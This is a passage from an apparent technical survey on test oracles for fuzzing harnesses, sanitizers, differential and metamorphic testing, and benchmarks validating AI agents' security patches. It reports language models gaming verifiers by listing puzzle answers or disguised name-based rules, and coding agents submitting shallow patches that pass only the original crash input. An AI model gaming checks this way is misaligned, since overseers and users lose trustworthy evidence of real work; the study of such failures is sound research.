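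*JANUS* describes a similar check, in which execution must reach the target's address in the compiled library and then cover new branches beyond the function's opening instructions. A fake version of the target defined inside the harness would have a different address, so this check should also reject it, whatever its name.

### What a check on names can miss

HarnessAgent's check for fakes looks only for a definition of the target, but a model can also invent a function needed to prepare for the call. Yang and colleagues show this with a harness for BIND 9, the software that runs many internet name servers. The target, `dns_message_parse`, reads a message from a buffer object, which the harness should have prepared with the library's `isc_buffer_init`. The model hadn't received that function and wrote its own, `create_buffer_mock`, which allocated memory and filled in the fields.

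The check would allow this function because its name differs from the target's. The harness failed to compile, partly because the model had called functions that no longer existed. With fewer such mistakes, the harness might have compiled and called the real target with a badly prepared buffer. The target might then have rejected every input immediately, or crashed for a reason unrelated to any bug in BIND.

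A rule against defining any functions in the harness would be too strict, because a harness for libGEOS, for example, has to define an error handler. The system must distinguish the functions a harness may define from those that must come from the library.

Sheng and colleagues check for this in two ways. A language model reads the harness to judge whether it uses the library's real code or a local copy, which could catch an invented setup function as well as an invented target. This covers more than the syntax-tree check, but it depends on the model reading the code correctly. QuartetFuzz can also run the harness in a debugger to confirm that the required setup functions run before the target. For BIND, it would check that `isc_buffer_init` ran before `dns_message_parse`. The debugger's result is reliable, but a model still has to list the required functions from the library's headers and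 existing callers, citing a file and line for each requirement.

### When an early crash is a real bug

The short test run can also reject a good harness. If a harness finds a real bug in its first minute, the usual loop treats the crash as a mistake in the harness and prompts the model to fix it. For example, if the target crashes on an empty input that it should handle, the model may make the harness skip empty inputs, which stops the crash and hides the bug.

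Zhang and colleagues justified the rule by arguing that fuzzers had already tested their 86 functions heavily, so a crash within a minute was probably the harness's fault. To exempt crashes caused by known bugs, they fuzzed the projects with existing harnesses for ten days of processor time, studied the bugs they found, and wrote filters to recognise them. A harness that quickly found a new bug would still fail. The assumption that an early crash is the harness's fault is weakest for functions that nobody has fuzzed before, which are the ones OSS-Fuzz-Gen is meant to reach.

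When a harness causes a crash, QuartetFuzz uses a language model to decide whether the fault lies in the harness or the library. The model repairs the harness if the harness is at fault. If the library is at fault, the model keeps the harness and reports the bug. The researchers generated 115 harnesses for 23 projects, and early testing produced 81 crashes. The model attributed 44 to the harnesses and 37 to the libraries, and a rule against all crashes would have treated those 37 as failures too.

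The maintainers' responses support most of the model's verdicts on library bugs. Sheng and colleagues submitted 42 reports, including five for bugs they found in later runs. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two. The paper's false-positive rate of 4.8% is the share of all 42 reports that were rejected, but 11 were still awaiting a response. Maintainers rejected about 6% of the 31 they had decided. These figures don't measure how many real bugs the model wrongly attributed to a harness, because nobody submitted those.

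Most automatic harness generators produce false alarms. When Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent on 11 libraries, it found 15 real bugs, but faulty harnesses caused another 43 crashes. Some harnesses called an internal function before the library was ready for it, and others passed invalid arguments or freed memory that the library still needed. A sanitizer can show where a memory error occurred, but its trace often points into the library even when the harness caused the error.

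Sherman and Nagy's system, OGHarn, is an exception. Much like the other systems, it judges harnesses by whether they compile, run and change coverage, yet developers confirmed all 41 bugs it found in 20 libraries. On the same libraries, 40% to 100% of Hopper's reported bugs were false. OGHarn doesn't use a language model. It builds harnesses by combining and altering calls to functions declared in the library's headers, so it is unlikely to call functions that are internal or don't exist. Simple checks may be enough when the generator can make only certain kinds of mistake, but relying on the headers also prevents OGHarn from fuzzing internal functions they don't declare.

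### Whether a real caller could cause the crash

OSS-Fuzz-Gen targets internal functions, where false crashes are harder to avoid. Amusuo and colleagues give an example from LibRaw, a library for reading photographs in camera formats. Its function `crxDecodePlane` takes a pointer to a structure that describes an image and uses the structure without checking it. One generated harness passed up to 2,048 random bytes instead. If the data is smaller than the structure, the function reads past the end of the data and crashes. But this can't happen in normal use if every real caller passes a valid structure.

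FalseCrashReducer adds two agents to OSS-Fuzz-Gen to handle such cases. One agent reads the target and the code that calls it, then lists the conditions for using the target correctly. For `crxDecodePlane`, the list included a valid image structure, a setup function that must run first, and an upper limit on the plane number. The system gives these conditions to the model that writes the harness.

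Amusuo and colleagues tested this on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of harnesses that met all the listed conditions rose from 38.9% to 63.1%. These figures come from Gemini's own assessments, of which the researchers checked a small sample. But the total number of crashes fell by only about 5%, from 5,080 to 4,835. The researchers examined 20 of the remaining crashes. Sixteen occurred in functions the agent had not studied, of which twelve were in other functions that the harness called and four were deeper in the code. Three resulted from incomplete conditions, and one occurred because another agent had suggested a change to improve coverage, and the change broke one of the conditions.

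The other agent examines crashes after they happen. It works out which input caused the crash, how real callers create that input, and whether their checks would have prevented it. It then judges whether the crash could happen through one of the project's external entry points. The agent dismissed 1,696 (61%) of the 2,785 crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen had attributed to bugs in the programs.

In one case, a function in the data-format library FlexBuffers read the last two bytes of its input without checking that there were two, and the harness crashed it with a single byte. The agent found that the project's command-line program, `flatc`, first verifies that the data has at least three bytes, so it judged the crash impossible in normal use. That is reasonable for `flatc`, but FlexBuffers is a library, and another program might call the function without that check. Whether the crash counts as a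 bug depends on whether the library requires callers to check the data first.

The 61% reduction counts every report the agent dismissed, whether or not it was right to do so. Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of its analyses in detail and found only 10 reliable. In five of the others, the agent had the wrong location for the crash, mostly because an earlier agent had explained the cause to it poorly. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same conclusion all three times for 68% of them. For one of the rest, it judged the crash possible in one run because a user could set a value to zero, and impossible in another because it assumed no user would.

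The filter therefore saves maintainers work, but it probably also hides some real bugs, and the study doesn't estimate how many. Amusuo and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which the system builds the complete program and looks for an input that causes the same crash through a normal entry point. If it finds one, nobody has to rely on the agent's reading of the code, but the search could also miss an input that would cause the crash.

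## Oracles that need no expected output

A harness that reaches its target is useful only if the fuzzer can detect a failure there. Besides watching for crashes, testers can use rules that a correct program must satisfy on every valid input, such as "never read outside an array" or "unpacking a compressed file gives back the original". A computer can check such a rule on as many inputs as the fuzzer produces. A violation shows that something is wrong, but a program can often satisfy the rule without doing what it is meant to do.

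### Sanitizers

Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory outside the object they are supposed to use. Often nothing visible happens, because the program uses a neighbouring value and continues. A sanitizer stops the program at that point, so the fuzzer detects a crash.

The best-known sanitizer is AddressSanitizer, or ASan, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues at Google described in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). ASan keeps a record, called *shadow memory*, of which bytes the program may use. Each shadow byte describes a block of eight ordinary bytes. A value of 0 means the program may use all eight, a value *k* from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first *k*, and a negative value means it may use none. ASan also places forbidden areas called *redzones* around each object, so that a small overrun lands in a redzone rather than in another object.

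Suppose a program creates an array of 10 bytes at address 1000. Its positions run from 0 to 9, at addresses 1000 to 1009. The block from 1000 to 1007 has the shadow value 0. The next block, from 1008 to 1015, contains the last two bytes of the array and six bytes of redzone, so its shadow value is 2. A faulty loop now tries to read one byte at position 10, which is address 1010. Just before the read, code that the compiler inserted carries out these steps:

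1. It divides 1010 by 8 and drops the remainder, which gives 126, then adds a fixed offset to get the address of the shadow byte.
2. It loads the shadow byte and finds *k* = 2.
3. Since *k* is not 0, it takes the position of the address within its block (1010 − 1008 = 2) and adds the size of the read (1), which gives 3.
4. Since 3 is greater than *k*, it reports an error and stops the program.

For a correct read at position 9, step 3 gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is not greater than *k*, so the read goes ahead. ASan also catches many uses of freed memory. It marks the memory as forbidden and quarantines it for a while before the program can reuse it. On a standard set of benchmark programs, these checks slowed execution by 73% on average.

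An ASan report is strong evidence that the program broke the rule, although a faulty harness may have caused the error. A run without a report is much weaker evidence that the program followed it. If a program reads position 500 of a 100-byte array, the address may lie beyond the redzone and inside another object, where ASan allows the read. ASan also misses overruns within a single object. If a record stores an eight-character name followed by the user's permissions, writing a ninth character changes the permissions, but ASan puts no redzone between the fields because that would change the record's layout.

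*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers* (Vintila, Zieris and Horsch, 2024) measured such gaps with 232 small test cases in 820 variants, each containing a memory bug. On average, ASan detected 54% of the accesses outside an object and 83% of the errors involving freed memory. EffectiveSan, which works out the bounds of the object or field that a pointer refers to, detected 94% of the accesses outside an object. The test cases cover the possible combinations of bug features, however common each one is, so these figures don't measure the share of real bugs that a sanitizer would find.

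A function that does nothing satisfies ASan, but a repair system that can edit declarations could game it more directly. ASan lets programmers exempt a function from checking by adding an attribute to its declaration, which is meant for rare code that reads unusual addresses on purpose. Adding the attribute to the faulty function would stop the error reports from that function.

### Differential testing

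Sanitizers don't check whether a program's answer is right. *Differential testing* gives the same input to several programs that should produce the same output and looks for disagreements, as PatchDiff did with pairs of patches. It suits compilers because several exist for the same language and the correct translation of a large program is hard to work out by hand.

Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If two compilers agree and a third does not, the third is probably wrong.

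One bug they found affected a three-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. One number was signed and the other unsigned, and the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned true.

The comparison is valid only if the test program has a single correct meaning. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, including adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Two compilers can handle such a program differently without either being wrong. Much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding these cases, for example by wrapping arithmetic in functions that check for overflow. Without such precautions, real bugs would be hard to find among the false alarms.

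In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler system. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But most of the reported bugs were crashes, according to a later paper on compiler testing, and a tester can notice a crash without comparing outputs. Crashes are also easy to hide. Yang, Chen and colleagues observe that compiler writers could reduce their measured crash rate to zero by removing error messages and always returning a success code. GenProg exploited the same weakness in libtiff's tests.

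Differential testing misses any error that all the programs share. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written separately from the same specification shared a substantial number of errors. The Csmith researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in the optimisation stages, where compilers represent programs in very different ways. But their experience can't rule out errors shared by every compiler, because those would have produced no disagreement to investigate.

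When a search system compares several programs written by the same language model, their errors are less likely to be independent, because the model may make the same mistake about the task each time. If a candidate copies the program it is compared against, the two will always agree, even where the original is wrong.

### Metamorphic relations

When there is no second program, testers can compare a program's outputs on related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), proposed this and showed how a correct answer can suggest further tests. In one example, a faulty binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, runs on the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25, so searches for 18 and 40 should return positions 5 and 7. The program finds neither number, because it skips one element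 too many whenever it moves to the upper half.

A later review with the same main title, by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), gives a formal definition. For a target function *f*, a *metamorphic relation* is a condition

*R*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)), with *n* ≥ 2,

that must hold between two or more inputs and their correct outputs. To test a program *P*, the tester replaces *f* with *P*, runs it on a source input, uses the relation to construct one or more follow-up inputs, and checks whether *R* still holds. If it does not, at least one of the outputs is wrong, though the relation doesn't show which.

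*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell whether that is right, but sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, so the program should return the same value for π − 12, apart from rounding. In the notation above, if *x*₂ = π − *x*₁, then *f*(*x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁).

This relation alone is very weak, because any constant function satisfies it. The table tests five candidate programs against this relation and two others that hold for the sine function.

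| Candidate *f*(*x*) | *f*(π − *x*) = *f*(*x*) | *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*) | *f*(*x*)² + *f*(π/2 − *x*)² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin *x* | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| −sin *x* | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| sin 5*x* | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The constant 0.5 fails the second relation because 0.5 is not −0.5. The constant 0 passes it but fails the third, because 0² + 0² is not 1. The three relations rule out every constant function, but −sin *x* and sin 5*x* still pass. A test with one known answer, *f*(π/2) = 1, would reject −sin *x* but not sin 5*x*, since 5π/2 is one full turn more than π/2. Rejecting sin 5*x* would take a different kind of relation or another known value.

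Additional relations help most when they constrain the program in different ways. *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) found that, for each of six programs, an average of three to six diverse relations exposed at least 90% of the faults a complete oracle could detect.

That result may not carry over to a search loop. The study used faults planted in working programs, and nobody had selected those faults for satisfying the relations. A search that uses the relations as its success check keeps whatever satisfies them, so its wrong answers will be ones the relations miss. For example, one relation for a sorting routine is that shuffling the input must not change the output, and a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

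### Equivalence modulo inputs

Metamorphic relations also make it possible to test a compiler without a second compiler. Le, Afshari and Su showed how in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). They call two programs *P* and *Q* equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if

*P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*,

whatever the programs do on other inputs. A correct compiler must preserve this, so the compiled versions of *P* and *Q* must also agree on every input in *I*.

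Their tool, Orion, makes suitable pairs by running *P* on the inputs in *I*, recording which statements execute, and randomly deleting some of the others. The new program, *Q*, must behave exactly like *P* on those inputs. But the compiler has to produce code that works for every input, so the deletions can change how it optimises the rest of the program.

In one case, Orion started with a program from GCC's test suite that the compiler Clang compiled correctly. One function had ten checks, each of which would abort the program if a value was wrong. All the values were right, so none of the abort commands ran, and Orion deleted five of them. This made the function small enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it. Two optimisations then conflicted, and Clang left out instructions that should have set up some of the program's data.

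Orion found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM in eleven months. Most were wrong-code bugs, unlike those Csmith found. Many of the starting programs came from Csmith, so the two methods work well together. Because Orion compares a compiler only with itself, it can detect errors that all compilers share, but not errors that affect *P* and *Q* in the same way. For example, a compiler that turned every program into one that prints nothing would pass all of these tests.

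### Round trips, invariants and contracts

Many programs come in pairs in which one undoes the other, such as an encoder and a decoder. A *round-trip property* requires that decode(encode(*x*)) = *x* for every valid *x*. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 look for such properties in 100 Python packages and test them on generated inputs. One function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary, a table of labelled values, into chunks. Joining the chunks should have rebuilt the dictionary, but the function returned the first chunk repeatedly.

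A round-trip check shows only that an encoder and decoder together preserve the information in the inputs tried. If encryption and decryption functions both return their input unchanged, every message passes the check even though none is secret. An encoder and decoder can also share a mistake, such as putting the month before the day in a format that requires the opposite order. A round-trip check can also pass because it never runs, as happened for years in the libyaml harness.

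An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every run, or every time the program reaches a certain point. Unlike a metamorphic relation, it can apply to a single run. For example, the sine of a number must lie between −1 and 1. Maaz and colleagues' agent found a bug in the numerical library NumPy by testing the invariant that samples from a certain probability distribution are never negative. Rounding errors had made some of them negative.

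Invariants are often easy to satisfy. The agent's instructions include a sorting example, `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, which requires the output to contain the same distinct values as the input. This is even weaker than a permutation check, because sets ignore repeats.

A *contract* states what a function's caller must ensure and what the function must then guarantee. Programmers often write both kinds of condition as assertions, which stop the program if they are false. Csmith can add assertions to the programs it generates, as John Regehr, one of its developers, explains. For example, an assertion might require that a pointer is either null or points to the variable *x*. If it fails, either Csmith or the compiler is wrong. But if the pointer is always null, the assertion passes without testing anything about *x*. Similarly, a function can never break its contract's guarantees if the conditions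 on its callers are too strict for any caller to meet.

All of these oracles can also reject correct programs if the tester chooses a property that the program was not meant to have. The agent reported that the `easter()` function in a date library sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give the date in the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 reports and judged 56% of them valid. They had first excluded the 20% of reports that a model scored lowest, so the valid share of all 984 may be lower.

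Newer agents also differ in which properties they test. *PBT-Bench* (2026) contains 100 problems based on real Python libraries, with planted bugs that the libraries' own tests miss. It reports that the best agent found 83% of the bugs by writing properties from the documentation, and that sixteen combinations of model and prompt together found 99.5%.

### Why passing every check is still not proof

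Each of these oracles checks a *necessary* condition of correctness, meaning one that every correct program satisfies. In Barr and colleagues' terms, such an oracle is complete but not sound. If *C* is the set of correct programs and *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ are the sets of programs that satisfy each condition, then

*C* ⊆ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ.

Adding another condition can shrink the set on the right, but some wrong programs may remain, as −sin *x* and sin 5*x* did. Chen, Kuo and colleagues point out that even all of a function's metamorphic relations together might not be equivalent to an oracle. A program that passes every test may also break a condition on an untested input.

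A proof can cover every input, but only for the parts of a program and the properties that someone has specified. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved much of it correct. Csmith still found bugs in it, but they were in unproved parts of the compiler or came from a limit missing from the description of the processor's instructions. After the developers extended the proofs, Csmith ran for about six years of processor time without finding another case where CompCert generated wrong code.

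### Language models that listed the examples

A metamorphic relation can also expose language models that game a check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if it gets every label right.

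Some models listed the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound, and so on) instead of writing a general rule. Others disguised the list as a rule, for example by making a train eastbound if it included one of several cars identified by name. Both kinds of answer passed the usual check, although the instructions asked for the pattern in the trains' features.

Helff and colleagues exposed these shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars while leaving their colours and other features unchanged. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 does not, because no train has that name any more. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the check with the new names.

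They found about 500 shortcuts, more than 90% of them in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models tested, produced 368. The table shows results for selected models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the general rules and the shortcuts, which is the score each model would have received from the usual check.

| Model | General rule | Shortcut | Score on the usual check |
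|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano would have ranked first on the usual check, although it found a general rule for only 3% of the puzzles. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. Over all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Mini produced none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. It also found many more general rules at high effort, so the extra computation improved its real performance.

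Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards those that pass. None of the models without this training took shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo-3 models that had it. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models. The comparison suggests that this training can lead to shortcuts, but it doesn't show that it always does.

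A training experiment provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the puzzles, rewarding one copy with the usual check and the other with the renamed version. After about 250 training steps, the first copy's score on the usual check began to exceed its score on the renamed puzzles. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. The second copy's gap stayed close to zero.

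Renaming removes the reward for answers that depend on names, but it doesn't guarantee a general rule. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of features, such as "one red car and two short blue ones", and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would pass both versions of the check as long as no westbound train fit any of the descriptions, because renaming doesn't change the features. Testing the rule on trains the model had not seen would be more likely to expose the problem.

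## Testing security patches with fuzzing and a reference fix

Someone who reports a vulnerability usually supplies a proof-of-concept input that makes the program crash or triggers a sanitizer error. As a success check, a repair system can run that input on the patched program and accept the patch if neither happens. This check needs no expected output, but passing it is weak evidence that the bug is fixed. A patch can pass by adding a guard just before the line that crashed, which blocks one route to the bug but may leave others open. It can also pass by removing the feature that the input used.

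### Fuzzing the patched program

Trying many more inputs is one way to strengthen the check. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) does this for patches by GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. Its tool, Opad, uses the fuzzer AFL to alter inputs from the developers' own tests, then runs the altered inputs on both the buggy program and the patched one. One of its oracles looks for crashes, and the other uses Valgrind to detect memory errors and leaks.

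A large program usually has other bugs, so even a correctly patched version may fail on some inputs. Counting failures that the buggy program shares would have led Opad to reject correct patches for 53% of the bugs. Opad therefore counts only new failures. If *T* is the set of all tests, *B* the tests that the buggy program fails and *P* those that the patched program fails, Opad rejects the patch when

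|(*T* \ *B*) ∩ *P*| > 0.

One libtiff bug was a condition that read `nstrips > 1` instead of `nstrips > 2`. When the condition was true, the program ignored the sizes stored in an image file and estimated them instead, which it should do only for malformed images. SPR's first patches disabled the estimate, for example by adding `&& 0` to the condition. When AFL supplied malformed images, the patched program used a garbage value as an array index and crashed. Opad rejected 13 of these patches, and SPR then reached the correct one.

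Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75.2%), but 248 of those were for a different libtiff bug. Opad rejected every overfitting patch for that bug. It also rejected the correct patch, because fixing the bug let the program reach an obsolete assertion. For the remaining bugs, Opad rejected 73 of 179 overfitting patches (41%).

As with GenProg, better filtering led to few new repairs. With the crash oracle alone, SPR correctly repaired 12 bugs, up from 11. With both oracles, it repaired only 10, because the memory oracle rejected correct patches for two PHP bugs.

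Like sanitizers, neither oracle checks whether the program's answer is right. In the libtiff bug with the faulty overflow check, the buggy program rejected valid data. All 1,312 generated inputs revealed this difference from the corrected program, but the oracles could not use it because a rejection is not a crash. Yang and colleagues found inputs that distinguished the buggy program from the corrected one for nine of the 45 bugs. For the other 36, no generated input did so, and even a perfect oracle could not have used the inputs to tell whether a patch had fixed the bug. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) adds that the memory oracle is specific to C and similar languages, since those that manage memory automatically, such as Java, have almost no errors of this kind.

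### Patches at the crash site

Some benchmarks for AI agents still test a patch only on the original proof-of-concept input, including SEC-bench, a set of 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, and it passed 97.3% of the tasks.

In 81% of its patches, Codex edited a function on the *crash trace*, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. That is often the right place, but in 92 tasks the developers fixed the bug elsewhere. In those tasks, 64% of Codex's patches still edited a function on the trace.

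A vulnerability in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows what can go wrong. A compiler translates a Ruby program into bytecode, which a virtual machine executes. If a function call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own register. If there are 15 or more, it should pack them into an array and put the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine how to read them.

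The bug affected certain assignments in which a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra places. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, since 13 + 2 = 15, but one condition used 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the following happened:

1. The compiler compared 13 with 14 and left the arguments unpacked.
2. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments and expected an array.
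3. It treated the first argument as a pointer to that array and read memory it should not have.
4. AddressSanitizer reported the error in the virtual machine, with no sign of the compiler on the crash trace.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, which came from assigning to part of a string. But other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way, and assigning to part of an array still caused the memory error.

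The patch also left a bug that doesn't cause a crash. If the first of the 15 arguments is an array, it passes the agent's check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the whole argument list. The program then continues with the wrong arguments and no warning.

Memorisation may also have raised the 97.3% score, because models could have seen the official fixes during training. Shen and colleagues compared patches by three agents with the developers' patches, using a similarity score based on the edits and the surrounding code. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were similar enough to count as likely memorised, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and could not run anything. This evidence is at best suggestive, because many memory errors have an obvious one-line fix, and an agent that can search the code and test its work may arrive at the developers'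 patch without having seen it.

### How PatchBench chooses and disguises its bugs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each task is based on a real vulnerability that the project's developers fixed outside the functions on the crash trace.

They also required some distance between the fix and the crash. Let *F*_c be the set of functions on the crash trace, and *F*_p the set of functions active when the program first reaches the code that the developers changed. A task qualifies only if

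|*F*_p ∩ *F*_c| / |*F*_p ∪ *F*_c| ≤ 1/2.

If each set has six functions and they share three, the overlap is 3/9, so the task qualifies.

To make a remembered fix less useful, the researchers moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project. They reversed the developers' fix to create an edit that restored the bug. They then searched the project's history for the newest version in which the edit applied, the program compiled and the proof-of-concept input triggered the same error. Finally, they renamed variables, reordered code and made other changes that preserved behaviour, so that the old patch no longer applied. For each of the three agents, at most 1.4% of patches on the resulting tasks looked memorised.

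PatchBench compares patches with a reference fix, so that fix must be correct. The researchers audited each fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and discarded tasks where the recorded fix didn't address the cause. One such fix, for a memory error in the graphics library Skia, had only changed the format of the fuzzer's inputs, which stopped the old proof-of-concept input from triggering the bug but left the bug in place.

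### How PatchBench validates a patch

PatchBench first generates inputs that resemble the proof-of-concept input. A directed fuzzer follows the path that input took through the program and branches off at different points, then an ordinary fuzzer explores more widely, each for ten minutes. The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with four for the ordinary one.

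PatchBench runs every input on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference fix. An input that triggers the reported error in the first but not the second joins the crashing set. An input that causes no error in either joins the benign set. The agent's patch then has to pass these checks:

1. No input in the crashing set may trigger a sanitizer error. The patched program can either process such an input or reject it.
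2. No input in the benign set may trigger a sanitizer error.
3. For each benign input, the program's output must match that of the program with the reference fix. Depending on the program, this means decoded values, generated files or other results.
4. The patched program must pass every unit test that the program with the reference fix passes.

The third check compares final outputs because two correct programs can work differently inside. Before using this check, the researchers run the reference version three times on each input and discard inputs whose output varies.

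In the mruby case, the first check would catch the remaining crash in array assignment, and the third would catch the silent use of the wrong arguments, if the fuzzers found suitable Ruby programs. But the third check doesn't cover the crashing set. If the agent's patch rejects a valid input that used to crash the program, or gives a wrong answer for it, only the unit tests could reveal the mistake.

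### What the agents' patches got wrong

Shen and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and model, most with a budget of five dollars per task. For eight of them, the table shows the share of tasks on which each passed each part of the validation. "Behaviour" covers the checks on benign inputs and the unit tests, and "solved" means that the patch passed everything. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Atlantis had four times the budget of the others.

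| Agent | Original input | All crashing inputs | Behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
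| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, the average pass rate was 83.1% on the original input and 45.3% on the full validation, so testing on the original input alone inflated the average by a factor of 1.83. It also misranked the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth on the original input but eighth on tasks solved, behind a version with Gemini 3.5 Flash that had stopped far fewer of the original crashes.

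The agents could run the original input any number of times while they worked, which helps explain why the best ones nearly always passed it. On the tasks that Codex failed to solve, its patch still passed the original input about 93% of the time. In the earlier formula, *s*/*f* is about 1.07, so a pass barely changes the odds that a patch by Codex is correct. The ratio may be higher for vulnerabilities in general, because PatchBench selects bugs that are hard to fix from the crash trace.

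Codex produced 81 patches that passed on the original input but failed the full validation. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete check near the crash. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, it enlarged one array just before the overflow, but the same malformed values could still reach other arrays.

Other patches stopped every known crash but changed what the program did. The 3D-model library Assimp had a loop that skipped a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by deleting the block that extracts information about encrypted connections, much as GenProg had deleted other features.

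Raising the limit to $25 per task increased Codex's share of solved tasks only from 59.2% to 61.5%. At the original budget, 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent. Buttercup and RoboDuck did worse than Codex with the same model, mainly because of their scaffolds. Buttercup produced no patch in almost a quarter of the tasks because its search tool failed to find the relevant code.

Shen and colleagues checked whether the validator rejected correct patches or accepted incorrect ones. Comparing outputs could wrongly reject an alternative fix, as happened with some of the differences PatchDiff found. They reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison, and all were wrong. But they don't report a similar review of patches that failed the unit tests. They also found that 7.1% of the accepted Codex patches and 6.8% of the accepted Atlantis patches left the cause partly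 unfixed. Excluding these lowers Codex's result from 59% to about 55%.

### Patch validation in the AI Cyber Challenge

Seven teams reached the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Their systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, looking for vulnerabilities in C and Java projects and patching them. The projects contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, most of them written for the competition so that models could not have memorised the fixes. DARPA weighted patching a vulnerability three times as heavily as finding one.

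A patch had to preserve the program's functions and stop the crashes. In the final, it had to work against all the teams' crashing inputs, according to *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, the company that built Buttercup. This rewarded teams for fixing the cause of a bug instead of filtering out one input. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could lower another's accuracy score with an input that got past its patch, so rivals also had a reason to look for weaknesses. The organisers also reviewed submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the patching part of Atlantis.

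In *SoK*, a study by organisers and members of several teams, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found that all seven systems compiled the patched program and ran at least one crashing input before submission. Six also ran the project's tests, three used a language model as a judge, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program.

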